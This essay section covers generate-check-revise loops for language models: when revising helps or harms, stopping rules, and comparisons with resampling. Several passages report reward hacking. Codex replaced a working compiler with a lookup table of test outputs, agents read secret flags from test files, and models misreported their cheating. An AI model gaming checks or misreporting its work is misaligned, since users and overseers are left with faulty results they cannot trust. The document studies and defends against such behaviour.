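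### The point where revising does harm

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a noisy loop with four probabilities:

- u: false acceptance by the checker
- v: false rejection by the checker
- a: a revision turns a wrong draft into a correct one (repair)
- b: a revision turns a correct draft into a wrong one (damage)

In the earlier formula for precision, a and b stood for the checker's error rates. Here they describe the generator.

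Let q be the share of drafts that are correct before a round in which the generator revises all of them. Afterwards the share is

q′ = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

Subtracting q gives the change:

q′ − q = a − (a + b)q = (a + b)(q* − q), where q* = a/(a + b).

The share therefore rises if it starts below q* and falls if it starts above. Each round multiplies the distance from q* by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, q* is 0.75 and the distance shrinks by 40% per round:

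| Correct at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

After enough rounds, the quality of the first drafts no longer matters. Good and bad starting points both end near 75%.

### Taking the checker's verdict into account

The checker helps by limiting which drafts the generator revises. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are correct, u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. The checker rejects 9 of the correct drafts and 7 of the wrong ones, so 56% of the rejected drafts are correct. Because this is below the 75% boundary, revising them increases the expected number of correct drafts. Of the 9 correct drafts, 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 stay correct, and 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 of the wrong ones are fixed, which raises the total from 90 to 91.2. Revising all 100 drafts would have lowered it to 84.

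A more destructive generator reverses the result. If b is 0.5, the boundary drops to 37.5%, and revising the same 16 drafts leaves 6.6 correct. The user would then be better off with a draft that the checker had rejected than with its revision.

VRR-Stop, the method Wu and colleagues propose, makes this calculation for each draft. It keeps a belief, an estimated probability that the current draft is correct, and runs the checker M times per round. If S of those checks accept the draft, Bayes' rule changes the belief from q to

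q(1 − v)ˢv^(M−S) / [q(1 − v)ˢv^(M−S) + (1 − q)uˢ(1 − u)^(M−S)].

The update is easier to follow in odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. With the error rates above, each acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each rejection divides them by 7. Suppose two of three checks accept a draft. If the belief was 90% beforehand, the odds rise from 9 to 11.6, which is 92%, and the loop stops. If the belief was 50%, it rises only to 56%, and the loop continues with a revision. A majority vote would have stopped the loop in both cases. The revised draft starts with a belief of 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.3 ≈ 64%, which the next checks update.

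The rule can also allow for cost. If a correct answer is worth £2 and a round costs 10p, a revision is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.05. Subtracting this threshold from *a* moves the boundary to (0.3 − 0.05)/0.4, or about 63%. Wu and colleagues set the threshold to zero in all their experiments.

They estimate a and b from up to 300 pairs of drafts, before and after revision, labelled for correctness. They estimate u and v without labels, by collecting repeated verdicts on many drafts and fitting two groups to the acceptance counts, assuming that the group with the higher acceptance rate contains the correct drafts. This method cannot work for a checker that always returns the same verdict on the same draft, such as a unit test, so estimating its error rates requires labelled examples. The update also treats the M verdicts on a draft as independent, so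 a mistake the judge makes every time would count as M separate pieces of evidence.

### Where the 60-point gain comes from

Wu and colleagues' main result comes from 500 GSM8K problems, with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, as both generator and judge. VRR-Stop finished with 72.2% correct after an average of 0.72 revisions per problem, compared with 11.6% after five fixed rounds of revision.

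The experiment made revision far more harmful than it would normally be by altering a number or a condition in the problem statement, but only in the copy that the generator used for revising. The judge and the final scoring used the original. In one problem, a charge applied every 10 minutes. The first draft correctly gave $75 but passed only four of eight checks. The generator then revised it from a copy that said "every 17 minutes" and got $40, which passed six. Across the experiment, b was 0.786, so revising a correct draft broke it nearly four times out of five.

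The comparison also favours VRR-Stop because the fixed-round baseline revised drafts that the checker had already accepted, which few practical loops would do. Returning the first draft unrevised scored 70.0%, and VRR-Stop scored 2.2 points higher (95% interval −0.4 to +4.8). Stopping as soon as a majority of the eight checks accepted the draft scored 69.0%.

The small lead over majority voting may be an accident. With error rates estimated from labelled data, the same rule scored 69.0%, and with the true probabilities it scored 69.4%. The label-free estimate of u was 0.19 too low, which made acceptances look more convincing than they were, so the loop stopped sooner. This happened to help because most revisions in the experiment did harm.

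A stricter threshold that required 85% of the checks to accept (seven out of eight) did worse, scoring 56.2%. Given this judge's false rejection rate of 0.177, a correct draft would miss that threshold about 43% of the time if the checks were independent, compared with about 4% for a majority vote. Each miss triggered another risky revision, so requiring more evidence before accepting a draft is cautious only if revising is safe.

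The other results vary a great deal. "Altered" marks the experiments with a changed problem statement, VRR-Guard is the fallback rule described below, and all figures are percentages of correct final answers:

| Task and generator | First draft | Five fixed rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
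| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K altered, Mistral-7B | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K altered, Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

On the unaltered GSM8K problems, running a fixed five rounds did best, beating VRR-Stop by three points, or six of the 200 problems. Revisions made only 2% of correct drafts wrong there, so stopping early could gain little.

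In the same experiment, a and b did not stay constant. With the values from the first round, the formula predicts about 94% correct after five rounds, but the generator reached 87.5%. Its repair probability fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, presumably because it had already fixed the easy mistakes. The boundary is therefore useful for judging the next round, but it predicts the fifth poorly.

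Wu and colleagues also report that revision can lower accuracy even with a stronger checker. When they used a specialised scorer that separated right from wrong answers much better, accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 9.7% after five fixed rounds. This drop is weak evidence about the checker, because the fixed-round procedure does not use its verdicts. It is more worrying that accuracy also fell, to 66.3%, under their stopping rule, even when the rule used the true probabilities.

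### A fallback for unreliable checkers

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B. As a judge, the model accepted 39% of correct drafts and 36% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. The label-free method works only when there are two distinguishable groups. Without them, it estimated the false rejection rate at 0.077 when the true value was 0.609.

Suppose the belief that a draft is correct starts at 80%, and three of eight checks accept the draft. With the true error rates, the belief stays at 80%. With the estimated rates, it falls to about 0.2%, because a checker that rarely rejected correct drafts would hardly ever reject one five times out of eight. The loop therefore revised drafts it should have left alone. The belief was too low, not too high as the paper's appendix claims, since a belief that was too high would have stopped the loop.

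For such cases Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, a cautious form of keeping the best draft. A revision replaces the kept draft only if it passes at least five more of the eight checks than that draft did. A first draft that passes four or more can therefore never be replaced, because a revision would have to pass at least nine. The rule brought Llama-3-8B back to 79.3%, a point below the score of its first drafts. In most of the other tests, scores also stayed close to those of the first drafts, which limits the damage from revision but also much of the possible gain. The researchers chose the margin of five by trying zero to eight on the same seven experiments. They tested the two rules separately, so their algorithm's automatic switch between them is still untested.

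The boundary a/(a + b) assumes that the new draft always replaces the old one. The calculation changes if the program can return the old draft, because a broken revision then does harm only when the checker rates it above the old draft. For most builders, measuring a and b is probably more useful than a sophisticated rule. A hundred labelled drafts and one revision of each will show whether b is closer to 2% or 79%. If b is small, the first-pass rule with a limit of a few rounds is enough. If it is large, the loop should keep the old draft unless the evidence for the new one is strong, and the builder should find out why the generator breaks correct work.

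### When more passes stop meaning more correct drafts

The four probabilities also give the share of drafts that the checker accepts:

pass rate = (1 − v)q + u(1 − q).

As long as u (the share of incorrect drafts that pass) and v (the share of correct drafts that fail) stay constant and the checker is better than chance, the pass rate can rise only if more drafts are correct. But u may grow during the loop as the generator finds changes that satisfy the checker without making the drafts correct. For example, if v is 0.1 and u rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the share of correct drafts stays at 60%, the pass rate rises from 62% to 74%.

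When a draft satisfies only the checker, researchers call it reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the loop keeps whatever passes the check, including some drafts that are wrong.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave an early demonstration that revision can raise a model judge's scores without raising human ones. They had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise each of 23 college application essays for five rounds, with the same model also acting as judge. Three people graded each version with the same scoring guide. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising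 by the end.

The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which had identical instructions but saw only the current essay, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and not statistically significant when they saw different numbers, though with 23 essays the study could have missed a smaller effect there. People agreed with GPT-3.5 that the essays' grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw depth, detail and style stop improving after one round or get worse. These models are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones, but giving the judge only the current draft is still a simple precaution.

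### Coding agents and visible tests

Unit tests don't drift towards the generator's opinions as a model judge can, but they cover only a finite number of cases. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs over many steps, can fit its program to those cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leaves the user with a faulty program. Its 30 tasks ranged from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent could see and run tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The written specification covered everything in the hidden tests, and a reference program passed both sets.

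The agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests almost everywhere. The hidden scores were often much lower:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, earlier version of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| C compiler, version finally chosen | 97% | 0% |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% |

The compiler is the clearest case of keep-best selection going wrong. OpenAI's agent Codex first wrote a real compiler. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each test program and printed the stored output. The search program around the agent kept whichever version passed more visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

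The database had a more ordinary fault. The agent had written separate code for each type of query, and the pieces did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure far more often than deliberate exploits. They still call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, which seems too broad, because the hidden tests are harder and an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on them. Whether the agent meant to exploit the tests matters little to someone who has to rely on the program.

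Longer runs did not close the gap, and in several settings it grew. Among the largest 10% of gaps, the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler's by 25. More tests help if the agent could have written the missing part but had no reason to.

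### How often current models cheat

Some models deliberately cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

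The test covers 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, so small differences mean little. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than gaming a checker. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The rates are a reason to be careful with particular models, but they don't predict how often a revision loop will return a faked result.

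Training may explain part of the variation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found exploits in 0.6% of cases for one and 13.9% for the other, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

Even an exact check can have low precision if the agent can get the answer without solving the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, where the agent proves success by producing a secret text. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not genuine. Some models found published solutions online, and others read the secret from the test system's own files. An explicit ban with a list of forbidden actions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under one of the prompts meant to stop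 them.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated cannot replace an audit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) found that models did not consistently report attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the late rounds of a failing loop deserve the most suspicion, and a tight limit on rounds may reduce cheating as well as save money.

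### Keeping some checks back

The most useful precaution is a held-out check, one that the generator never sees and the loop never uses to choose or stop. The builder runs it on the draft from every round and compares the results with the checker's. In these invented figures for 100 requests, the held-out check is a careful human reading:

| Round | Accepted by the checker | Correct on the held-out check |
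|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 1 | 66 | 58 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 83 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 59 |

Between rounds 2 and 4, the number of accepted drafts rises from 75 to 90, but the held-out result stays flat, going from 60 to 59. Chance alone can move a result on 100 requests by several points, so the one-point drop is not evidence that the drafts got worse. But the 15 extra passes came with no extra correct drafts, and the number of accepted drafts that are wrong rose from at least 15 to at least 31. This loop should stop after one or two rounds.

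The held-out score can stay flat while the checker's pass rate rises even if the drafts aren't exploiting the checker. If the checker had been rejecting correct drafts because of their formatting, later rounds could gain passes by fixing the formatting without changing the substance. Reading a dozen newly accepted drafts will usually show whether this happened.

For code, the held-out tests should combine features and use fresh inputs, as in SpecBench. They catch faults of every kind but don't identify cheating very well, because ordinary bugs fail them too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that gave coding agents the chance to tamper with their tests, found that model judges were better than held-out tests at spotting cheating. The code often contains clues. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists programs that branch on the names of test files, on sample inputs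 or on the exact text a test expects. A sudden jump in passes from a much shorter program, as with the lookup-table compiler, is another reason to read the code. Running the final tests from a clean copy that the agent could not edit prevents the simplest kind of tampering.

The kettle notice needs something similar. After a few rounds of violation reports, its generator may produce "kinder to your monthly outgoings", which neither the phrase list nor the judge catches. The shop could have someone who has not seen the reports read 20 accepted notices and write down what each one promises. If several promise lower bills, the shop needs to reword the ban and give the judge new examples. The builder then has to collect fresh notices for the next reading, because the old ones were used to revise the checker.

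## Does revising beat drawing more samples?

A loop with a budget of five calls gets five chances to pass the checker, so it should beat a single call even if its violation reports are useless. A fair test compares the loop with checked resampling, which has the same model, checker and budget but uses every call to generate a new draft from the original prompt. Revising helps only to the extent that the loop scores higher than checked resampling.

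### What fresh drafts alone would achieve

Suppose each draft is correct with probability p and the checker makes no mistakes. One draft fails with probability 1 − p. If the drafts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Resampling could therefore do better than a revision loop that raises the success rate from 20% to 60% in five calls. Resampling also stops at the first success, so it would use an average of 0.67/0.2 ≈ 3.4 drafts per request instead of five.

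The formula gives too high a figure when some requests are harder than others. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), coding agents solved roughly 65% of tasks, but a second independent run succeeded only 16% of the time when the first run on a task had failed.

It is therefore better to calculate the baseline for each request and then take the average. If c of N drafts for a request are correct, a random selection of n drafts includes a correct one with probability

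1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 correct drafts out of 16, a selection of five succeeds 71% of the time.

### When revising should win

Revising is the better use of a call if it is more likely to fix the failed draft than a new draft is to succeed on the same request. If the two calls use different numbers of tokens, the better one has the higher chance of success per token.

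Revising works better than resampling for large outputs. Suppose a draft must meet 50 constraints and meets each one independently 90% of the time. Only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of drafts meet all 50, so resampling would take 194 drafts on average to produce a correct one. But a typical draft breaks only five constraints. If each revision fixes 90% of the broken ones and leaves the others alone, 60% of drafts are correct after one revision and 95% after two.

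The same reasoning applies to any draft that narrowly fails the constraints, and to tasks where a correct first draft is too rare to find by sampling, such as the exact-length requests studied by Jiang, Liu and colleagues.

Revising should do worse than drawing more samples when the draft takes the wrong approach. A program built on an unsuitable algorithm may need a complete rewrite, but a generator given the old program tends to make only small edits, which researchers call anchoring.

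### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

The first careful test outside programming used 100 instances of each of four problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 these tasks:

- In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it assigns a limited number of colours to nodes so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour.
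- In Blocksworld, it plans a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with disguised names for the objects and actions.

The loop ran for up to 15 rounds and kept all earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt. In one version, GPT-4 criticised its own answers. In the others, a sound checker reported only that the answer was wrong, or named the first error, or listed every error. For checked resampling, the researchers sent the original prompt again until the same checker accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of instances solved:

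| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Loop with self-critic | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, pass/fail | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors | not applicable | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Checked resampling, 15 drafts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Checked resampling, 25 drafts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
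| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

The self-critic did badly on graph colouring partly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop would replace a good answer with a worse one.

Resampling with 15 drafts achieved at least 60% of the gain from the best kind of feedback, and all of it on graph colouring. With 25 drafts, it beat every loop on three of the four problems. The extra drafts don't necessarily give resampling an unfair budget, because a loop has to process its earlier drafts again in every round and resampling doesn't. By the fifteenth round the prompt contains 14 earlier drafts, and over the whole run the model rereads drafts 105 times.

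Blocksworld is an exception. Naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh drafts and 60% with pass/fail feedback. Stechly and colleagues' claim that the level of feedback made very little difference holds only for the other three problems. Blocksworld plans may have been easier to repair because GPT-4 solved 40% of instances at the first attempt and could often keep the moves before the first error. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 probably produced few plans worth repairing.

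### The LLM-Modulo proposal

The same research group proposed a general design based on these findings in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). Language models suggest plans, and outside checkers determine which ones to accept. "Hard" critics test correctness, and a plan must pass all of them. "Soft" critics assess matters such as style and can be language models. A controller combines the critics' reports into the next prompt and can also vary the prompt to get a different kind of plan.

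People help write the domain's rules and clarify the request, but they don't guide individual rounds, since someone who knows the answer can unintentionally lead the model to it. Any plan the loop returns is as reliable as its hard critics, but the generator may never produce one they accept.

In the group's case studies, this kind of loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, 70% of logistics problems and about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. On a travel-planning benchmark, ten rounds raised success to about six times the baseline. Neither case study had a resampling control. The best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo had solved 0.7% of the travel requests, and at that rate ten fresh drafts per request with a sound checker could solve up to 6.8% of them. The sixfold gain is therefore good evidence for checking plans, but not that the feedback helped.

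### Code repair at an equal budget

A year earlier, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had made the comparison for programming in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They had models write several programs, run the tests, explain each failure and write repairs. They counted every first draft and repair towards the budget.

On 300 programming challenges, when GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each one once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh drafts. When it wrote two first drafts and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh drafts. Starting with more varied drafts made it more likely that at least one was close to correct. Repeated repairs of the same program added little.

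The quality of the explanations also limited the repairs. GPT-4's explanations were inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for human programmers. Using the human explanations raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. The main comparison didn't count the tokens used to write explanations, but the trends were the same in a second analysis that counted all generated tokens.

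### The best attempt and the last one

A loop can also score higher by keeping an early draft that later revisions would have made worse. In *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked models to assign students to colleges. The assignment had to respect each college's capacity and leave no student and college who would both prefer each other to what they have. The target was the best such assignment for the students. The models had up to five attempts, with feedback on which properties the previous attempt lacked.

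Llama 3 8B respected the capacities in 46.8% of single-call answers, 43.9% of the loop's last attempts and 60.2% of its best attempts. Qwen 7B's last attempts respected capacities more often than its first, but its score on one of the stability tests fell from 26.3% to 7.6%. The reasoning model QwQ 32B did not show this decline. It found the target assignment 83.0% of the time with one call and 95.3% with the loop's last attempt.

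Fauchard and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from generating several different answers rather than from steady improvement. They did not test fresh drafts, so their results can't confirm this, but it is possible. Llama 3 70B found the target assignment in 2.3% of single calls and 8.2% of loops, and by the formula, five independent drafts could have found it up to 11% of the time.

### Anchoring on a failed program

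A more recent experiment separates the extra attempt, the sight of the failed program and the information in the test results. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on Python tasks they had failed. One group of retries used the original prompt again. The others added the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, or with the actual test output, or with the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault first. All retries used the same temperature. The table gives the percentage of 378 tasks solved:

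| Model size | Original prompt | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Resampling raised the smallest model's score by 18.3 points over a single call, while test feedback raised it by 12.2. The actual test output brought no measurable benefit over the bare notice, even though it quoted failing inputs from the same tests that produced the final score.

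When the prompt included the model's failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh drafts. Adding solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length was not the cause. The penalty for showing the failed program shrank as first drafts improved, from 13.8 points for the weakest model in a follow-up test to 1.9 for the 7B model.

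Results for larger models fit this trend. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared up to four repairs with five fresh drafts on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Resampling did better for Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% against 76.8%). Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both methods. Repair's lead on the 70B model is four problems, and the two methods used different temperatures, so this is modest evidence for repair.

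Arimbur also reports that repair always used fewer tokens than resampling, for example 112,000 against 231,000 for the 70B model. The resampling total appears to include all five fresh drafts even when the first one passed, whereas repair stopped at the first success. If resampling had also stopped there, it would have used roughly 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair.

The pattern also appears when models translate mathematics into formal language. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) reports that choosing among fresh drafts works better for weaker models, while refining drafts works better for stronger ones such as GPT-5.4.

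### Reasoning models

However, stronger models do not always revise well. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on competition mathematics and programming. Independent solutions beat a chain of revisions, even when the models could see error messages from failed tests during some of the programming revisions. Using the same method to select the best solution from each approach narrowed the gap on some programming tests but did not close it. With an ideal selector, the gap remained or grew.

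The researchers ruled out prompt length as the cause, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code made no clear difference to accuracy. But models reasoned much less when the prompt included an earlier solution, and their solutions were more alike. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts despite repeated error reports.

Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens. Because the revisions contained less reasoning, they used fewer tokens, and the gap might be smaller if both methods used the same number.

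Training a model to revise can reverse the result. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 36-billion-parameter model to write, judge and revise programs. They tested it on 456 competition problems. The model judged its own programs, and separate tests determined the final score. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, revising solved 49% of the problems, while choosing among fresh drafts solved 45%. Revising led at every budget they compared, but levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Running 16 independent chains, each with up to 16 rounds, reached 61% at 7.6 million tokens.

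Some of revising's lead may come from the judge's mistakes in choosing among fresh drafts. In a test of an earlier version of the model, at least one of eight fresh drafts was correct for 54% of problems, but the judge's choice was correct for only 48%. With a perfect checker, eight fresh drafts would have come close to the 55% that revising reached at a similar token count. But a perfect checker would also have helped the revising loop, so this does not settle which method would do better with one.

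Without an outside checker, the evidence is less favourable to revision. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared methods including *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* with a majority vote over fresh answers, using the same number of generated tokens. In 36 comparisons on small models, no method reliably beat the vote. In ten of them, all involving a model that inspected its own output, the method did reliably worse. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of first revisions reproduced the original solution exactly. Their method switches to a fresh draft when this happens, but with equal computation it only matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and did worse on the other two.

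*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite for a Qwen3 model on difficult science questions, where successive revisions beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points at equal token budgets. None of these comparisons includes a loop with a good outside checker, which could both select among the fresh answers and identify what the generator should fix.

### Agents that use tools and write code

For agents, starting again can take a lot of computation because one attempt may take many steps. *RubricRefine* (2026) tests agents that write code to call software tools, and checks that code against a list of criteria before running it. It includes the kind of control that a revision loop needs, a comparison with fresh drafts ranked by the same criteria. With OpenAI's o3-mini, one revision based on the failed criteria brought a clearly larger gain than four extra fresh drafts.

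Another option, between revising and starting again, is to reuse parts of earlier runs. *SWE-Replay* (2026) does this when a coding agent retries a software task. It solved more tasks than repeated complete runs and cut costs by up to 17.4%.

The 2024 result therefore still holds for many small models, and for some larger ones that repeat their mistakes, but it is no longer a safe general rule. Revising can beat drawing more samples when the checker identifies a fault the model can fix and the model acts on the feedback. It makes sense to start with several different drafts, revise the most promising ones once or twice, and draw a fresh draft if the revisions stop changing anything.

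### Controls for a fair test

Anyone who wants to know whether revising helps on their own task needs the following controls:

- **Tokens counted over every call.** The count should include critiques, checking and the earlier drafts that the model rereads. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the cost of verification would pay for about eight fresh draws if only output tokens count, but about 19 if input tokens count too. Both methods should stop at the first accepted draft.
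- **The same checker for the fresh drafts.** It should choose the best of n drafts by the same rule the loop uses. A majority vote is not a substitute, and neither is keeping the last draft, which is why the controls in Wei and colleagues' graph study leave the question open.
- **A separate checker for the final score.** If a checker accepts 5% of wrong drafts, it will accept at least one of 20 wrong drafts 64% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms that false acceptances become more common among drafts that pass only after many attempts. A loop may also learn to satisfy the checker in ways that fresh drafts do not.
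- **A tuned single prompt.** Both methods should start from the best available prompt, with every constraint stated clearly. Otherwise the feedback may help only by supplying an instruction that the first prompt left out, as Huang and colleagues found.

The test should also record how many revisions the loop made. In Mirzaei's experiments, the smallest model judged all its answers correct, so *Reflexion* never revised anything. Its score was therefore that of a single call, although it looked respectable for the cost.

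## Loops built on tests, program verifiers and proof checkers

Unlike a unit test, a program verifier can prove that a program meets a stated condition on every input, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a mathematical proof. Loops built on these tools have produced some of the method's most impressive results, but few of the studies included the equal-budget controls needed to isolate the effect of revising.

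### Proposing loop invariants

Loops inside a program are hard to verify because they may repeat any number of times. The usual remedy is a loop invariant, a statement about the program's variables that stays true however often the loop repeats. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It is true before the loop starts.
2. If it is true before one pass through the loop, it is still true after that pass.
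3. When the loop ends, it implies the condition that the programmer wants to prove.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, but a verifier can often check a proposed one. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) therefore used language models to propose invariants and an existing verifier, ESBMC, to check them. Their system, VerIbMC, keeps proved, disproved and unknown statements in separate stores.

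VerIbMC calls the model only when methods that use less computation fail. ESBMC first tries to verify the program unaided. If it can't, VerIbMC lists simple comparisons between variables and constants, and ESBMC tests each one. If the proved comparisons are not enough to verify the program, the model receives the program, the three stores and some worked examples, and proposes an invariant. When a proposal fails, VerIbMC splits it into parts, tests them separately and tries again with everything in the proved store. The next prompt contains the updated stores.

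One of the paper's examples is a short program:

- At the start, x is 1 and y can be any number.
- While x is at most 10, the program sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x.
- At the end, y must be less than 10.

| Stage | Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparisons | x ≥ 0 | proved |
| | x ≥ 1 | proved |
| | y ≥ 0 | disproved, since y can start anywhere |
| Model's proposal | y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11 | fails as a whole |
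| Parts of the proposal | y = 0 | disproved |
| | x = 1 or x + y = 11 | proved |
| All proved statements together | x ≥ 0, x ≥ 1, and x = 1 or x + y = 11 | sufficient |

When the loop ends, x is at least 11. That rules out x = 1, so x + y must be 11 and y is at most 0, which is less than 10. The model's proposal was wrong, but it contained the missing part, which VerIbMC recovered without asking for a revision.

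### How much the model and the feedback contributed

Pirzada and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 499 programs. They also ran a reduced version without the simple comparisons or the splitting of failed proposals:

| Model | Full system | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 431 | 428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 424 | 409 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 382 | 380 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 352 | 328 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 342 | 307 |

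The best result was 431 programs solved (86.4%), compared with 282 for the strongest conventional verifier in the comparison. However, ESBMC and the simple comparisons solved 189 programs before any model call, so the model contributed to only about 240 of the 431. Across all models and versions, the model's first proposal solved 65% of the programs that needed a model, and 85% were solved within five rounds.

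The reduced version used the stores only to avoid testing the same proposal twice, so it was similar to checked resampling. For GPT-OSS-120B, it did about as well as the full system, whose three runs solved 428, 431 and 428 programs. Llama 3.1 8B gained more from the full system, but the simple comparisons explain that gain. They solved 75 programs, while the number solved by the model's own proposals fell by 39. These results support checking and recombining proposals but give little evidence that the feedback improved later proposals.

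Up to 14 of the successful proofs in each run hold only if the verifier treats integers as unbounded, whereas C integers have a fixed size and can overflow.

### Why raw counterexamples did not help

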